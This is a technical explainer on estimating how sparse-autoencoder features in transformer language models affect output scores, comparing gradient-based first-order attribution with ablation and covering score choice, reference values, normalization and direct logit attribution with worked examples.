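# First-order estimates of a feature's effect on model output, and their validation by ablation

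## Features, output scores and the effect of one on the other

A first-order estimate of a feature's effect predicts how much a neural network's output would change if that feature alone were removed from its internal computation, and it takes little compute. Ablation measures the change directly by removing the feature, running the network again and comparing the two outputs. Researchers who study the internals of large language models use the two together, because these models have far too many features to remove one at a time and because the estimates are sometimes wrong. A feature here is a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, usually found with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Many papers call features "latents".

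### The parts of the model that matter here

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back in. Because every contribution is added, one can subtract a single contribution and leave the others unchanged, which makes it possible to remove a feature.

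Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head takes information from one token's stream and adds it to another's, in proportions that depend on what the two streams contain. MLP layers process each position separately, passing its stream through a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Both kinds of layer are nonlinear, so doubling a change in the stream does not necessarily double the resulting change in the output.

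After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the stream, and the unembedding matrix turns it into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own vector in that matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the rescaled stream. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) therefore subtracts the median change from all the logit changes that an ablation causes. For the same reason, a common output score (the number whose change is being studied) is the logit of one token minus the logit of another.

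### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activation as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + e

Here x is the activation at one token position. Feature i contributes its decoder direction dᵢ, scaled by its activation aᵢ at that position, which is zero for nearly all features. The bias b is the same vector on every input, so it cancels in any comparison. The error term e is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

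Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the error term could account for up to 35%. For SAEs on the much smaller Pythia-70M, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put the error at 1–15% of the variance. The model's later layers use the error term as they use the rest of the stream, although it isn't attributed to any feature.

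For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions, x = (2.1, 1.7, 2.5), and two SAE features are active. We ignore the bias. Feature 1 has activation 2 and direction (1, 0, 0), so it contributes (2, 0, 0). Feature 2 has activation 3 and direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), so it contributes (0, 1.8, 2.4). The contributions add up to (2, 1.8, 2.4), and the error term is x minus this sum, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1).

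Suppose that the rest of the model is linear and that the output score is 0.5 times the first coordinate, plus 0.8 times the second, minus 0.6 times the third. On x the score is 0.91. Removing feature 1 while keeping everything else, including the error term, lowers the score to −0.09, so feature 1 contributed 1.0. Removing feature 2 instead leaves the score at 0.91. Feature 2 is more active than feature 1, but its positive effect through the second coordinate is cancelled by its negative effect through the third.

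### Why an active feature need not matter

In real models too, a direction may carry information that later layers barely use, or use for some other part of the output. Templeton and colleagues' best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", scored by the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the score most. The Los Angeles Lakers and California features, which one would expect to represent intermediate steps in the reasoning, ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they somewhat cherry-picked this prompt, and that with other baseline tokens the leading features can be more general ones about trivia questions or places.

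A feature's statistical association with the answer does not reliably indicate its effect on the output either. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by a measure of how their activations vary with the model's output across many prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much as removing the top-ranked feature did. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their aggregate results, so it illustrates the mismatch between rank and effect but cannot show how common it is.

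A feature's effect on an output score depends on the product of how strongly the feature is active and how sensitive the score is to its direction, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that on the word "short", the SAE feature that normally marks words beginning with S was inactive, and a feature for the word "short" represented the first letter instead. That feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, and removing it affected the model's spelling answer far more than removing any other feature.

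### The two quantities

The ablation effect of a feature is the output score with the feature intact minus the score after ablation. To ablate a feature, one sets its activation to a reference value, such as zero, an average, or its value on another prompt, and runs the rest of the model again. One changes only that feature's contribution and keeps the error term, as Chanin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues do, because dropping the error term would mix the loss of the feature with the loss of everything the SAE failed to capture. The later layers run on the altered stream, so the ablation effect includes all their nonlinear responses.

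The first-order estimate predicts that number without running the altered model. It treats everything after the feature as linear, as the toy case did, and reads the coefficients off the gradient g: for each number in the residual stream, the rate at which the score changes when one nudges that number. For a feature with activation aᵢ and reference value r, the estimate is

(aᵢ − r) × (g · dᵢ)

With r at zero, this is the formula Templeton and colleagues call "attribution". In the toy case g is (0.5, 0.8, −0.6), so the estimates are 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for feature 1 and 3 × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0 for feature 2. They match the ablation effects exactly, but only because the toy model is linear. In a real transformer the estimates differ from the ablation effects, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to nonlinearity in the layers downstream of the change.

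Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that a large gradient alone means that increasing the feature could push the model towards a given output. The first-order estimate multiplies the gradient by how far the feature is from its reference value on the prompt, so it picks out features that could push the output that way and were actually present.

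### Signs

Throughout, a positive effect means that the feature raises the score. In the Turkish example, the 23rd-ranked feature has a negative effect on the probability of "Turkish", because the probability rose when the feature was removed. Many papers instead report the score after the intervention minus the score before it, which reverses every sign, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking the order of subtraction first.

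| Work | Output score | Positive number means | To convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | logit difference | feature raises the score | keep the sign |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | log-loss on a completion, after minus before | feature makes the completion likelier | keep the sign, read as log-probability |
| Marks and colleagues | for example a log-probability difference, after minus before | feature lowers the score | flip |
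| Chanin and colleagues | correct letter's logit minus the mean of the others, after minus before | feature lowers the score | flip |
| Guo and colleagues | standardized log-probability of the answer, after minus before | feature lowers the score | flip |
| Zhang and Wang | for example a logit difference, after minus before | original activation lowers the score | flip |

The sign in the log-loss row is the easiest to get wrong. Loss goes up when the model does worse, so two reversals cancel and the sign is the same as for log-probability.

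### What each quantity costs

Ablation needs one forward pass (one run of the model on the prompt) for every feature at every position where it is active. The estimate needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back from the score through the layers and yields the gradient at every position at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced the gradient method as a substitute for direct intervention and estimated that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

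A prompt of ten tokens with 200 active features on each has 2,000 feature-position pairs. Ablating each pair separately takes 2,001 forward passes, including one without any ablation. Estimating all their effects takes about as much computation as three forward passes, plus 2,000 dot products, which add a negligible amount. Ablation therefore takes about 667 times as much computation. At a tenth of a second per forward pass, ablation takes about 200 seconds for this prompt, while estimation takes about a third of a second. For a thousand such prompts, the times grow to about 56 hours and five minutes. Running ablations in batches shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Starting each ablation run at the edited layer reduces both somewhat, though estimation can also save computation by stopping the backward pass at that layer.

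These figures assume a reference value of zero, so an inactive feature needs no ablation because setting zero to zero changes nothing. If the reference value is an average, the number of ablations can be much larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replace the stream's projection on each decoder direction with its average, and they typically use an SAE with 2 million features, so a full set of ablations would take 2 million forward passes for each token.

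The usual compromise is to estimate the effect of every pair and ablate only those with the largest estimates. For the ten-token prompt, ablating the top 100 pairs brings the total to about 103 forward passes, roughly a twentieth of the number needed to ablate every pair. Nanda recommends using the method this way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats large attribution scores as candidates to check by patching or ablation.

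### From an estimate to a claim about the model

A study that uses estimates to conclude that a feature matters to an output makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Testing whether a feature's first-order estimate predicts the effect of ablating it requires computing both for a set of features, with the same output score and the same reference value. The set has to include features with small estimates, because checking only the features with the largest estimates can reveal those that were overestimated but not those wrongly put near zero. Nanda considers missed features the worse error when the purpose is to search. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature in their case studies and found a correlation of 0.8 between estimate and ablation, which is good enough for ranking features, though individual estimates can still be far off. Guo and colleagues found that,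 in four models, the gradient estimate had the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations with a nonzero effect.

The next claim is that the chosen features have larger ablation effects than control features, which are ablated in the same way but chosen without regard to their estimates. This comparison is needed because almost any change to the stream moves the score a little, and the largest of 2,000 effects will look impressive whatever the features are. Close agreement between estimate and ablation doesn't establish the claim, since the two can agree on 2,000 effects that are all negligible. Dupre la Tour and Mossing show the typical range for random features behind their results, though they tested steering (adding a feature's direction to the activations) rather than ablation. Guo and colleagues compared features chosen by the gradient estimate with features chosen by correlation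 and other statistics, and found that those chosen by the gradient estimate had larger ablation effects on prompts not used to choose them. This is evidence for preferring the gradient estimate as a selection method, but it doesn't measure how far the chosen features stand out from random ones.

The final claim is that the feature therefore matters to this output. This requires some assurance that the ablation removed what the experimenter meant to remove, without pushing the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and that the effect is specific to this output rather than general to the subject. Templeton and colleagues tested this specificity by changing the question. When they asked for the biggest rival of the team Kobe Bryant played for, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had small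 ones, as expected if they had been helping to find a state capital in the original question. Even when these conditions are met, the claim is narrow. In Guo and colleagues' view, the effect of one specified intervention cannot show whether a feature is the sole mechanism behind a behaviour, or whether it is necessary or sufficient for it.

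## Choosing the output score and the kind of ablation

A feature's effect on a model's output depends on the output score and the kind of ablation. Changing either can change the effect's size, its sign and its rank among the effects of other features, so both choices come before any computation. If someone estimates effects for one score and ablation but measures them with another, a mismatch is only weak evidence about the quality of the estimates.

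Guo and colleagues build this into their definition, which starts from the edit, the change that an ablation makes to the model's activations. Let H stand for the activations before the ablation, Δ for the edit, and F for the score as a function of the activations. With the signs arranged so that a positive effect means the feature raises the score:

ablation effect = F(H) − F(H + Δ)

first-order estimate = −Δ · ∇F(H)

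Here ∇F(H) is the gradient of the score. The choice of score determines F, and the kind of ablation determines Δ. Changing a feature's activation from a to a reference value r adds (r − a)d to the residual stream, and substituting this for Δ recovers the formula (a − r) × (g · d).

### Output scores

The simplest score is the logit of one token. But a feature that raises all the logits by 3 has an effect of 3 on this score without changing the model's predictions.

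Subtracting a baseline removes the part of a feature's effect that the target and baseline share, so the choice of baseline affects which features stand out. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, ending "John feels", and scored the output by the logit of "sad" minus that of "happy". The two features with the largest effects, both by estimate and by ablation, were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. If a feature only led the model to name some feeling, it would raise both logits, and the two increases would largely cancel.

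In the Kobe Bryant prompt, Templeton and colleagues subtracted the logit of "Albany" because it was the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of every city and a further 0.5 to "Sacramento". Its effect is 0.5 relative to "Albany", but nearly 2.5 relative to the average logit of the whole vocabulary, another baseline they mention, because few tokens are cities. The "Albany" baseline isolates the feature's effect on the choice between the two cities, while the average also includes its effect on whether the model names a city at all. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the general trivia and geography features they found with some other baselines affect whether the model names a city, perhaps by keeping it from completing the sentence with a tautology.

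Chanin and colleagues average over a narrower set and subtract the mean logit of the 25 wrong letters from that of the correct one. They also considered subtracting the largest wrong logit. Suppose the correct letter has a logit of 10 and every wrong letter has 2, and an ablation raises one wrong letter to 12. The model now prefers the wrong letter, but the score based on the mean falls only from 8 to 7.6, while the score based on the maximum falls from 8 to −2. The maximum is harder to estimate, though, because its gradient depends only on the wrong letter that had the largest logit before the ablation, so the estimate can miss another letter that overtakes it. In their experiments, both scores gave nearly the same curves for how often one feature absorbs another in the first four layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the mean was slightly more conservative.

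Probabilities are easier to interpret than logits, but the same change in logits can produce very different changes in probability. If only two tokens are possible, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its logit minus the other's. The table shows how this probability changes when an ablation reduces m by 1.

| Logit difference before and after | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
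|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.150 (0.881 to 0.731) | 0.186 |
| 6 to 5 | 0.004 (0.998 to 0.993) | 0.004 |
| −6 to −7 | 0.002 (0.002 to 0.001) | 0.998 |

In every row, the feature multiplies the odds of the first token by e, about 2.72. However, ranking features by their effect on probability makes a feature look unimportant whenever the model is already confident. The effect on log-probability is also small when the token is nearly certain, but it is almost the same as the effect on the logit difference when the token is unlikely.

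The nonlinear conversion from logits to probabilities also adds error to the first-order estimate. At a logit difference of 2, the slope of the probability is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, so the estimate is 0.105, while ablation gives 0.150. Using the logit difference as the score removes this source of error, though the later layers and normalization steps still make the model nonlinear.

With more than two tokens, log-probability compares the token's logit with an average of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities. This makes it a reasonable default when no single alternative stands out. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer with teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct answer tokens as input instead of its own samples. They divide by the standard deviation within each task, which puts tasks on a common scale but hides the original size of an effect.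 An effect of 0.5 is a change of 1.0 in log-probability in a task with a standard deviation of 2, but a change of 0.2 in a task with a standard deviation of 0.4.

When no single token expresses a behaviour, one can use the summed log-probability of a whole completion, or its negative, the loss. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the loss to study misaligned completions. The log-probabilities can also be averaged over tokens, which changes the size of the measured effect. If an ablation lowers the log-probability of one token in a 20-token completion by 2, the sum falls by 2 and the average by 0.1. If it also raises another token's log-probability by 2, neither score changes and the feature appears to have no effect. Because the text is fixed, these scores measure the effect on the probability of that completion, which may differ from the effect on what the model would write.

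A reward or classifier score comes from a separate model that rates the finished text, for example for harmfulness. It can cover behaviour that has no fixed wording, but ordinary backpropagation cannot carry a gradient from the rating to the feature because the text consists of discrete tokens. A slight change to an activation either leaves the sampled text the same or changes a whole token. Ablation still works if the experimenter generates many texts with and without the feature and compares the average ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a hundred texts on each side give a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference between the averages, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.1. Backpropagation does work if the features belong to the rating model itself and the text is fixed, because the rating is then a differentiable function of that model's activations.

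### Reference values

Suppose a feature has activation 5 on a prompt, its average activation is 4, and the score's gradient along its decoder direction is 0.3. The estimated effect is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 relative to a reference value of zero, and (5 − 4) × 0.3 = 0.3 relative to the average. Both are correct, but the first estimates the feature's whole contribution, while the second estimates only the part due to its above-average activation on this prompt.

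The average depends on the prompts used to compute it. A feature active on 1% of all tokens, always with a value of 5, averages 0.05 over ordinary text, so ablating it to that average is almost the same as ablating it to zero. Over prompts built from the same template as the test prompt, the feature might average 4, and ablating it to that average would have a much smaller estimated effect.

Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another randomly chosen prompt. If the other prompts have activations of 3, 4 and 5, the estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which average to 0.3, the same as the estimate for the mean. The two always match because the first-order estimate is linear in the reference value. The average measured effect of resampling can differ from the effect of mean ablation, because the model's outputs at activations of 3 and 5 may not average to its output at 4.

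A counterfactual reference value is the feature's activation on a prompt paired with the original. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives someone the apple. GPT-2-small completes it with "John". The paired prompt replaces the names with other random names. A feature that tracks the sentence's grammar should have about the same activation on both prompts, so its estimate is near zero. If the activation of a feature that depends on the names drops from 5 to 1, its estimate is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

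Counterfactual values suit questions about one specific difference, but they require pairs of prompts that match token by token, which may not exist for broad behaviours. Li and Janson also point out that the replacement value still depends on the original input, so it can leak useful information about what the ablation was supposed to remove.

### Why zero can mislead, and optimal ablation

An ablation can hurt a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the later layers used. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value carries false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up with a combination of activations that never arose in training. The later layers haven't learned to handle such a combination, so the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

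Zero is an ordinary value for most SAE features, because they are inactive on nearly every token. But no text produces a zero for a feature whose activation always lies between 3 and 5. Even for a sparse feature, zero can be unrealistic given the values of the other features. Chanin and colleagues describe hierarchies in which one feature is active only when another is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. If an SAE represents the two separately, setting the "starts with S" feature to zero while leaving the "short" feature active represents the impossible case of the word "short" without an initial S.

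Li and Janson propose replacing the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average over a task. They measure damage as the loss of the ablated model's predictions relative to the full model's, and they find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average cannot be smaller than its smallest member.

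They tested this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small as the model completed sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this one, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
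| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual value | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than zero does. The correlations matter more for choosing features, because they show that zero ablation also ranks the components differently. However, counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because its replacement values can leak information, as Li and Janson acknowledge.

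Their experiments on circuits, small sets of connections meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task, offer a separate check. Researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for the names task and for a task about completing a range of years. When everything outside the circuit was optimally ablated, circuits of the same size found by an automatic search showed only 29% and 42% less damage than the handmade ones. With the other ablations, the search found circuits that had fewer connections and showed 70–85% less damage. If the handmade circuits do contain the important parts, which is plausible but unproven, the other ablations made them look much worse than they are.

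These results are a good reason to distrust zero ablation for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They don't show that it is equally bad for SAE features, which Li and Janson did not test and which usually have zero as a common value.

Optimal ablation is also awkward to combine with first-order estimates. The optimal constant can be used as r in the formula, but finding it takes many runs of the ablated model for each feature, which the estimate was supposed to avoid. Li and Janson's measure of damage also can't be estimated from the gradient at the unaltered model, because the damage is at its minimum there. Its gradient is therefore zero, and so is every feature's first-order estimate.

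Zero is a sensible first choice of reference value for a sparse feature, but a feature that is almost always active needs a mean or a counterfactual value. If a claim holds only under one reference value, it reflects that choice of value as much as the feature.

### One position or all of them

Templeton and colleagues set a feature to zero at one token position at a time, which shows where in the prompt it matters. Guo and colleagues instead edit every position except the first, which shows how much the feature matters to the prompt as a whole. Templeton and colleagues found several features that are strongly active on the token marking the start of a sequence, so leaving out the first position can make a large difference.

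The first-order estimate for several positions is the sum of the estimates for each, but the effect of ablating a feature at several positions at once can differ from the sum of its single-position effects. If a feature is active on two words and the model can take the information from either, removing it from one might lower the score by 0.1 and removing it from both might lower it by 2. Later layers may also compensate for part of the loss. Single-position ablations therefore cannot replace an ablation at all positions.

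Ablating a feature only at the final position, where the model predicts the next token, can miss its effect entirely. Guo and colleagues used a statistical test to select features for a task in GPT-2 and two Gemma models. About a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect, although a regression using only the final position predicted almost no effect for them. Nearly all the features in that third were inactive at the final position, so setting them to zero there would have changed nothing.

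The right position also depends on the layer. By around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has copied a word's first letter from the word's position to the position where the model answers. Ablating features on the word itself has little effect after that, so Chanin and colleagues stopped their measurements at layer 17. A small effect in a late layer may only mean that attention has already copied the information to another position.

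### The error term

Dropping the error term during an ablation can make a feature appear to have an effect when it has none. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the stream was (2.1, 1.7, 2.5), the score was 0.91 and feature 2 had no effect. Removing feature 2 and dropping the error term leaves only feature 1's contribution, (2, 0, 0), with a score of 1.0. The apparent effect of feature 2 is 0.91 − 1.0 = −0.09, all of which comes from the error term.

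One remedy is to drop the error term from both runs and compare the ablated reconstruction with the full one. In the example, both scores are then 1.0 and the effect is again zero. In a real model, though, the later layers would receive a stream missing the whole error term, and the gradient there may differ too. Keeping the error term in both runs avoids this because the unablated run is then exactly the original model.

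### Clamping an activation or projecting out a direction

Setting an SAE activation to zero, often called clamping, subtracts that activation times the feature's decoder direction from the stream. Projecting out the direction removes the stream's entire component along it, whatever its source. Suppose the feature with activation 5 has a decoder direction of length 1, and another active feature has activation 2 and a direction whose cosine with the first is 0.5. Clamping the first feature removes 5 units along its direction. Projection removes 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6 units, ignoring the bias and the error term, so the estimate rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Projection can also change the stream when the feature is inactive, because other features may overlap with its direction.

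Projection can help show which part of a feature produces its effect. In Chanin and colleagues' test on the word "short", ablating the "short" feature had an effect on spelling above 6. Projecting the "starts with S" direction out of that feature before ablating it nearly eliminated the effect, even though the cosine between the two directions was only 0.12.

### When the encoder matters

The SAE's encoder computes the feature activations from the stream. It usually ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or a JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero. These functions have kinks or jumps, which might seem to rule out a first-order estimate.

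If the experimenter reads off the activation, computes the edit and adds it directly to the stream, the encoder determines the size of the edit but isn't on the path from the edited stream to the output score. Guo and colleagues likewise note that the encoder enters their estimate only through the edit and doesn't affect the gradient.

The encoder does matter when the path passes through it, for example when the score is the activation of a feature in a later layer. Suppose the input to a later ReLU is 0.5 and the edit lowers it by 2. The linear estimate of the drop in activation is 2, but the actual drop is only 0.5. With a JumpReLU whose threshold is 1, lowering the input from 1.2 to 0.9 takes the activation from 1.2 to 0, a drop four times the estimated 0.3. For an inactive feature, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero no matter how close the feature is to switching on.

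Encoding the edited stream again also reintroduces the nonlinearity. The other features' activations may then change, so the ablation may no longer remove only one feature. Chanin and colleagues avoid this by changing only one activation after encoding.

The scale of the activations is a smaller source of error. Templeton et al. and Guo et al. both multiply the encoder's output by the length of the decoder direction, then treat the direction as having length 1. Without that multiplication, the estimate would be halved for a feature whose decoder direction originally had length 2.

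### What a paper needs to state

Another researcher can reproduce an estimate or ablation effect only if the paper states the following:

- The model, the SAE, the layer and the prompts, including how the paper averages over prompts.
- The formula for the score, with the exact target and baseline tokens. For a completion, this includes the text, whether the score is a sum or an average over tokens, and any standardization.
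- The order of subtraction. Chanin and colleagues' text describes a negative effect as a fall in the score, while their pseudocode subtracts the new score from the old one, which makes a fall positive.
- The reference value, on the same scale as the activations. An average needs the set of prompts behind it, a resampled value needs the sampling procedure, a counterfactual value needs the paired prompts, and an optimal constant needs the loss and the training data.
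- The token positions edited, and whether the ablation covers them one at a time or together.
- Whether the error term stays in both runs.
- Whether the edit changes the SAE activation or the stream's whole projection on the direction.
- Whether the other features keep their activations or the encoder computes them again after the edit.

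## Estimating the effect from activations and weights

The simplest estimate, usually called direct logit attribution, covers only a feature's direct effect. This is the part that reaches the output through the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, without passing through later attention or MLP layers. The estimate requires one forward pass and no gradient.

### The direct effect on a logit

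Let x be the residual stream after the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the next token, and let u be the target token's vector in the unembedding matrix. In its simplest form, normalization divides x by a scale s, the root mean square of its entries:

logit = (x · u) / s

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Both steps are linear, so we can absorb them into u.

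Since x is a sum of contributions, the logit splits into one term for each. A feature with activation a and decoder direction d contributes ad to x, and its term is

direct effect ≈ a × (d · u) / s

For a logit difference, u is the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If the reference value r is not zero, a − r replaces a. Suppose a feature has activation 4, its direction has a dot product of 0.9 with one token's vector and 0.3 with the other's, and the scale is 2. Its direct effect on the logit difference is 4 × (0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 1.2. With a scale of 3, it would be 0.8. Features at the same position share a scale, so ranking them doesn't require it, but comparing effects across positions or prompts does.

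The formula applies only at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the Kobe Bryant prompt, a feature active on "Bryant" has no direct effect on the logit of "Sacramento", because only attention can carry information from "Bryant" to the end of the sentence.

### Logit weights

Without the activation and the scale, the formula reduces to d · u, which depends on the weights alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, compute such a number for every token in the vocabulary and call the results the feature's logit weights. They studied a one-layer transformer, and their features are directions in the activations of its 512 MLP neurons. Each direction therefore has to pass through the MLP's output matrix before it reaches the stream:

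logit weights of feature i = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

Here π removes the mean, and L is a diagonal matrix that approximates the scaling in the normalization step. Bricken and colleagues then shift the weights so that each feature's median weight is zero, which doesn't affect the predicted probabilities.

One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Most of its logit weights are near zero, but a small, separate group of tokens, made up of Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them, has much higher weights. Based on these weights, the feature should make Arabic text more likely.

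Bricken and colleagues list three ways logit weights could overstate a feature's effect. The weights may be too small to matter even after multiplying by the activation. The feature may be active only where other features make the same tokens extremely unlikely, or the linear approximation of the normalization may be poor. To check, they set the Arabic feature to zero throughout a text and ran the rest of the model. Arabic tokens became less likely, especially where the feature had been strongly active, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. This confirms the direction of the estimate for a feature they had picked because it was easy to analyse. They don't report how closely the predicted and measured effect sizes agree.

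The method suits their model because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the MLP. The same is true of features in the output of a deep model's last layer. In both cases, normalization is the only nonlinear step between the feature and the logits.

### The normalization problem

Normalization alone can cause a large error. Suppose the stream is x = (3, 4), a feature contributes (3, 0), and the output score is the dot product of the normalized stream with (1, 0.5). The root mean square of x is √12.5 = 3.54, so the score is (3 + 2) / 3.54 = 1.41. With the scale frozen at 3.54, the feature's estimated effect is 3 / 3.54 = 0.85.

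Ablating the feature leaves (0, 4). The scale falls to 2.83 and the score is 2 / 2.83 = 0.71, so the ablation effect is 1.41 − 0.71 = 0.71. The frozen estimate is too high because the smaller scale raises the second coordinate's contribution from 0.57 to 0.71, which offsets part of the loss.

The other option is to take the gradient through the scale as well. The gradient of the score is then (0.113, −0.085), and the estimate is 3 × 0.113 = 0.34, less than half the ablation effect. Multiplying the whole stream by a constant doesn't change the normalized result, so this gradient has no component along x, and a feature that made up the entire stream would get an estimate of zero.

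For a much smaller feature, the gradient is the better choice:

| Feature's contribution to x = (3, 4) | Estimate with the scale frozen | Estimate with the gradient through the scale | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, reach a similar conclusion by mathematically analyzing the error over the whole normalized stream. Freezing the scale mostly increases the error when the original and altered streams are close together. It reduces the error when the streams have the same length but different directions, and usually also when their cosine similarity is below 0.5. They therefore expect freezing to be unhelpful for most single components, though they did not test this empirically.

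Unlike the gradient estimates, the frozen estimates add up to the score. This is because, as He, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treating the scale as a constant leaves the result of the computation unchanged. In the example, the frozen estimates for (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 0.85 and 0.57, which sum to the score of 1.41 up to rounding, while the gradient estimates are 0.34 and −0.34, which sum to zero. The frozen scale is therefore suited to dividing a logit among its sources, even where it predicts ablation poorly.

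*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) recommends freezing the scale, arguing that ordinary gradients include the amplification of the remaining components and so underestimate the importance of the one removed. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure a component's contribution before any compensation. But ablation in the full model also includes the compensation, so freezing the scale doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the ablation effect.

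The error from ignoring the change of scale also depends on the score. Suppose a component contributes 0.1 to a logit of 20, and removing it shrinks the scale by 0.5%. The remaining 19.9 becomes 19.9 / 0.995 = 20, so the ablation effect is zero. If the score were instead a logit difference of 2, the remaining 1.9 would become 1.91 and the ablation effect would be 0.09, close to the estimate of 0.1. A logit difference is usually the safer score because it is smaller, so the same change of scale alters it less.

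In a real model, the error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares direct logit attribution with measured direct effects for the attention heads of a GPT-2 model. The average error was 49% of the average size of the measured effects (95% confidence interval 30–66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero, which shows that LayerNorm caused it. These figures are for whole attention heads and don't measure the error for single features.

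### What later layers do to a contribution

For features in earlier layers, even an exact direct effect can be a poor guide to the total effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes how this happens with attention heads. A later head may amplify an earlier head's output, or counteract it so strongly that the total effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect. A later MLP may also convert a contribution that favours no particular answer into one that does. The direct effect is then near zero, even if the model depends heavily on the contribution.

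In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of cancellation in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. One attention head in the first layer, L0H2, adds a vector to the stream, and two layers later six of the eight heads add vectors pointing the opposite way. To measure how much of L0H2's output remains, they divided the dot product of that output and the stream by the output's squared length, so 1 means all of it remains and 0 means none. The ratio stayed near 1 until the six heads acted, then fell to 0.12. The six heads removed 91% of the output in the median case. When they hid L0H2's output from the part of each head that determines what it copies, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to that output.

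Direct logit attribution counts what L0H2 wrote as L0H2's effect and counts the erasure as the effect of the other heads. Janiak and colleagues measured the logit difference between the model's top two predictions on 30 text samples. For every 1.0 that L0H2 appeared to add to this difference, the six heads' responses to L0H2 removed about 0.61 on average, and the correlation between the amounts added and removed was −0.70. L0H2's net contribution was therefore closer to 0.39, and some further erasure seems to happen in the last layer.

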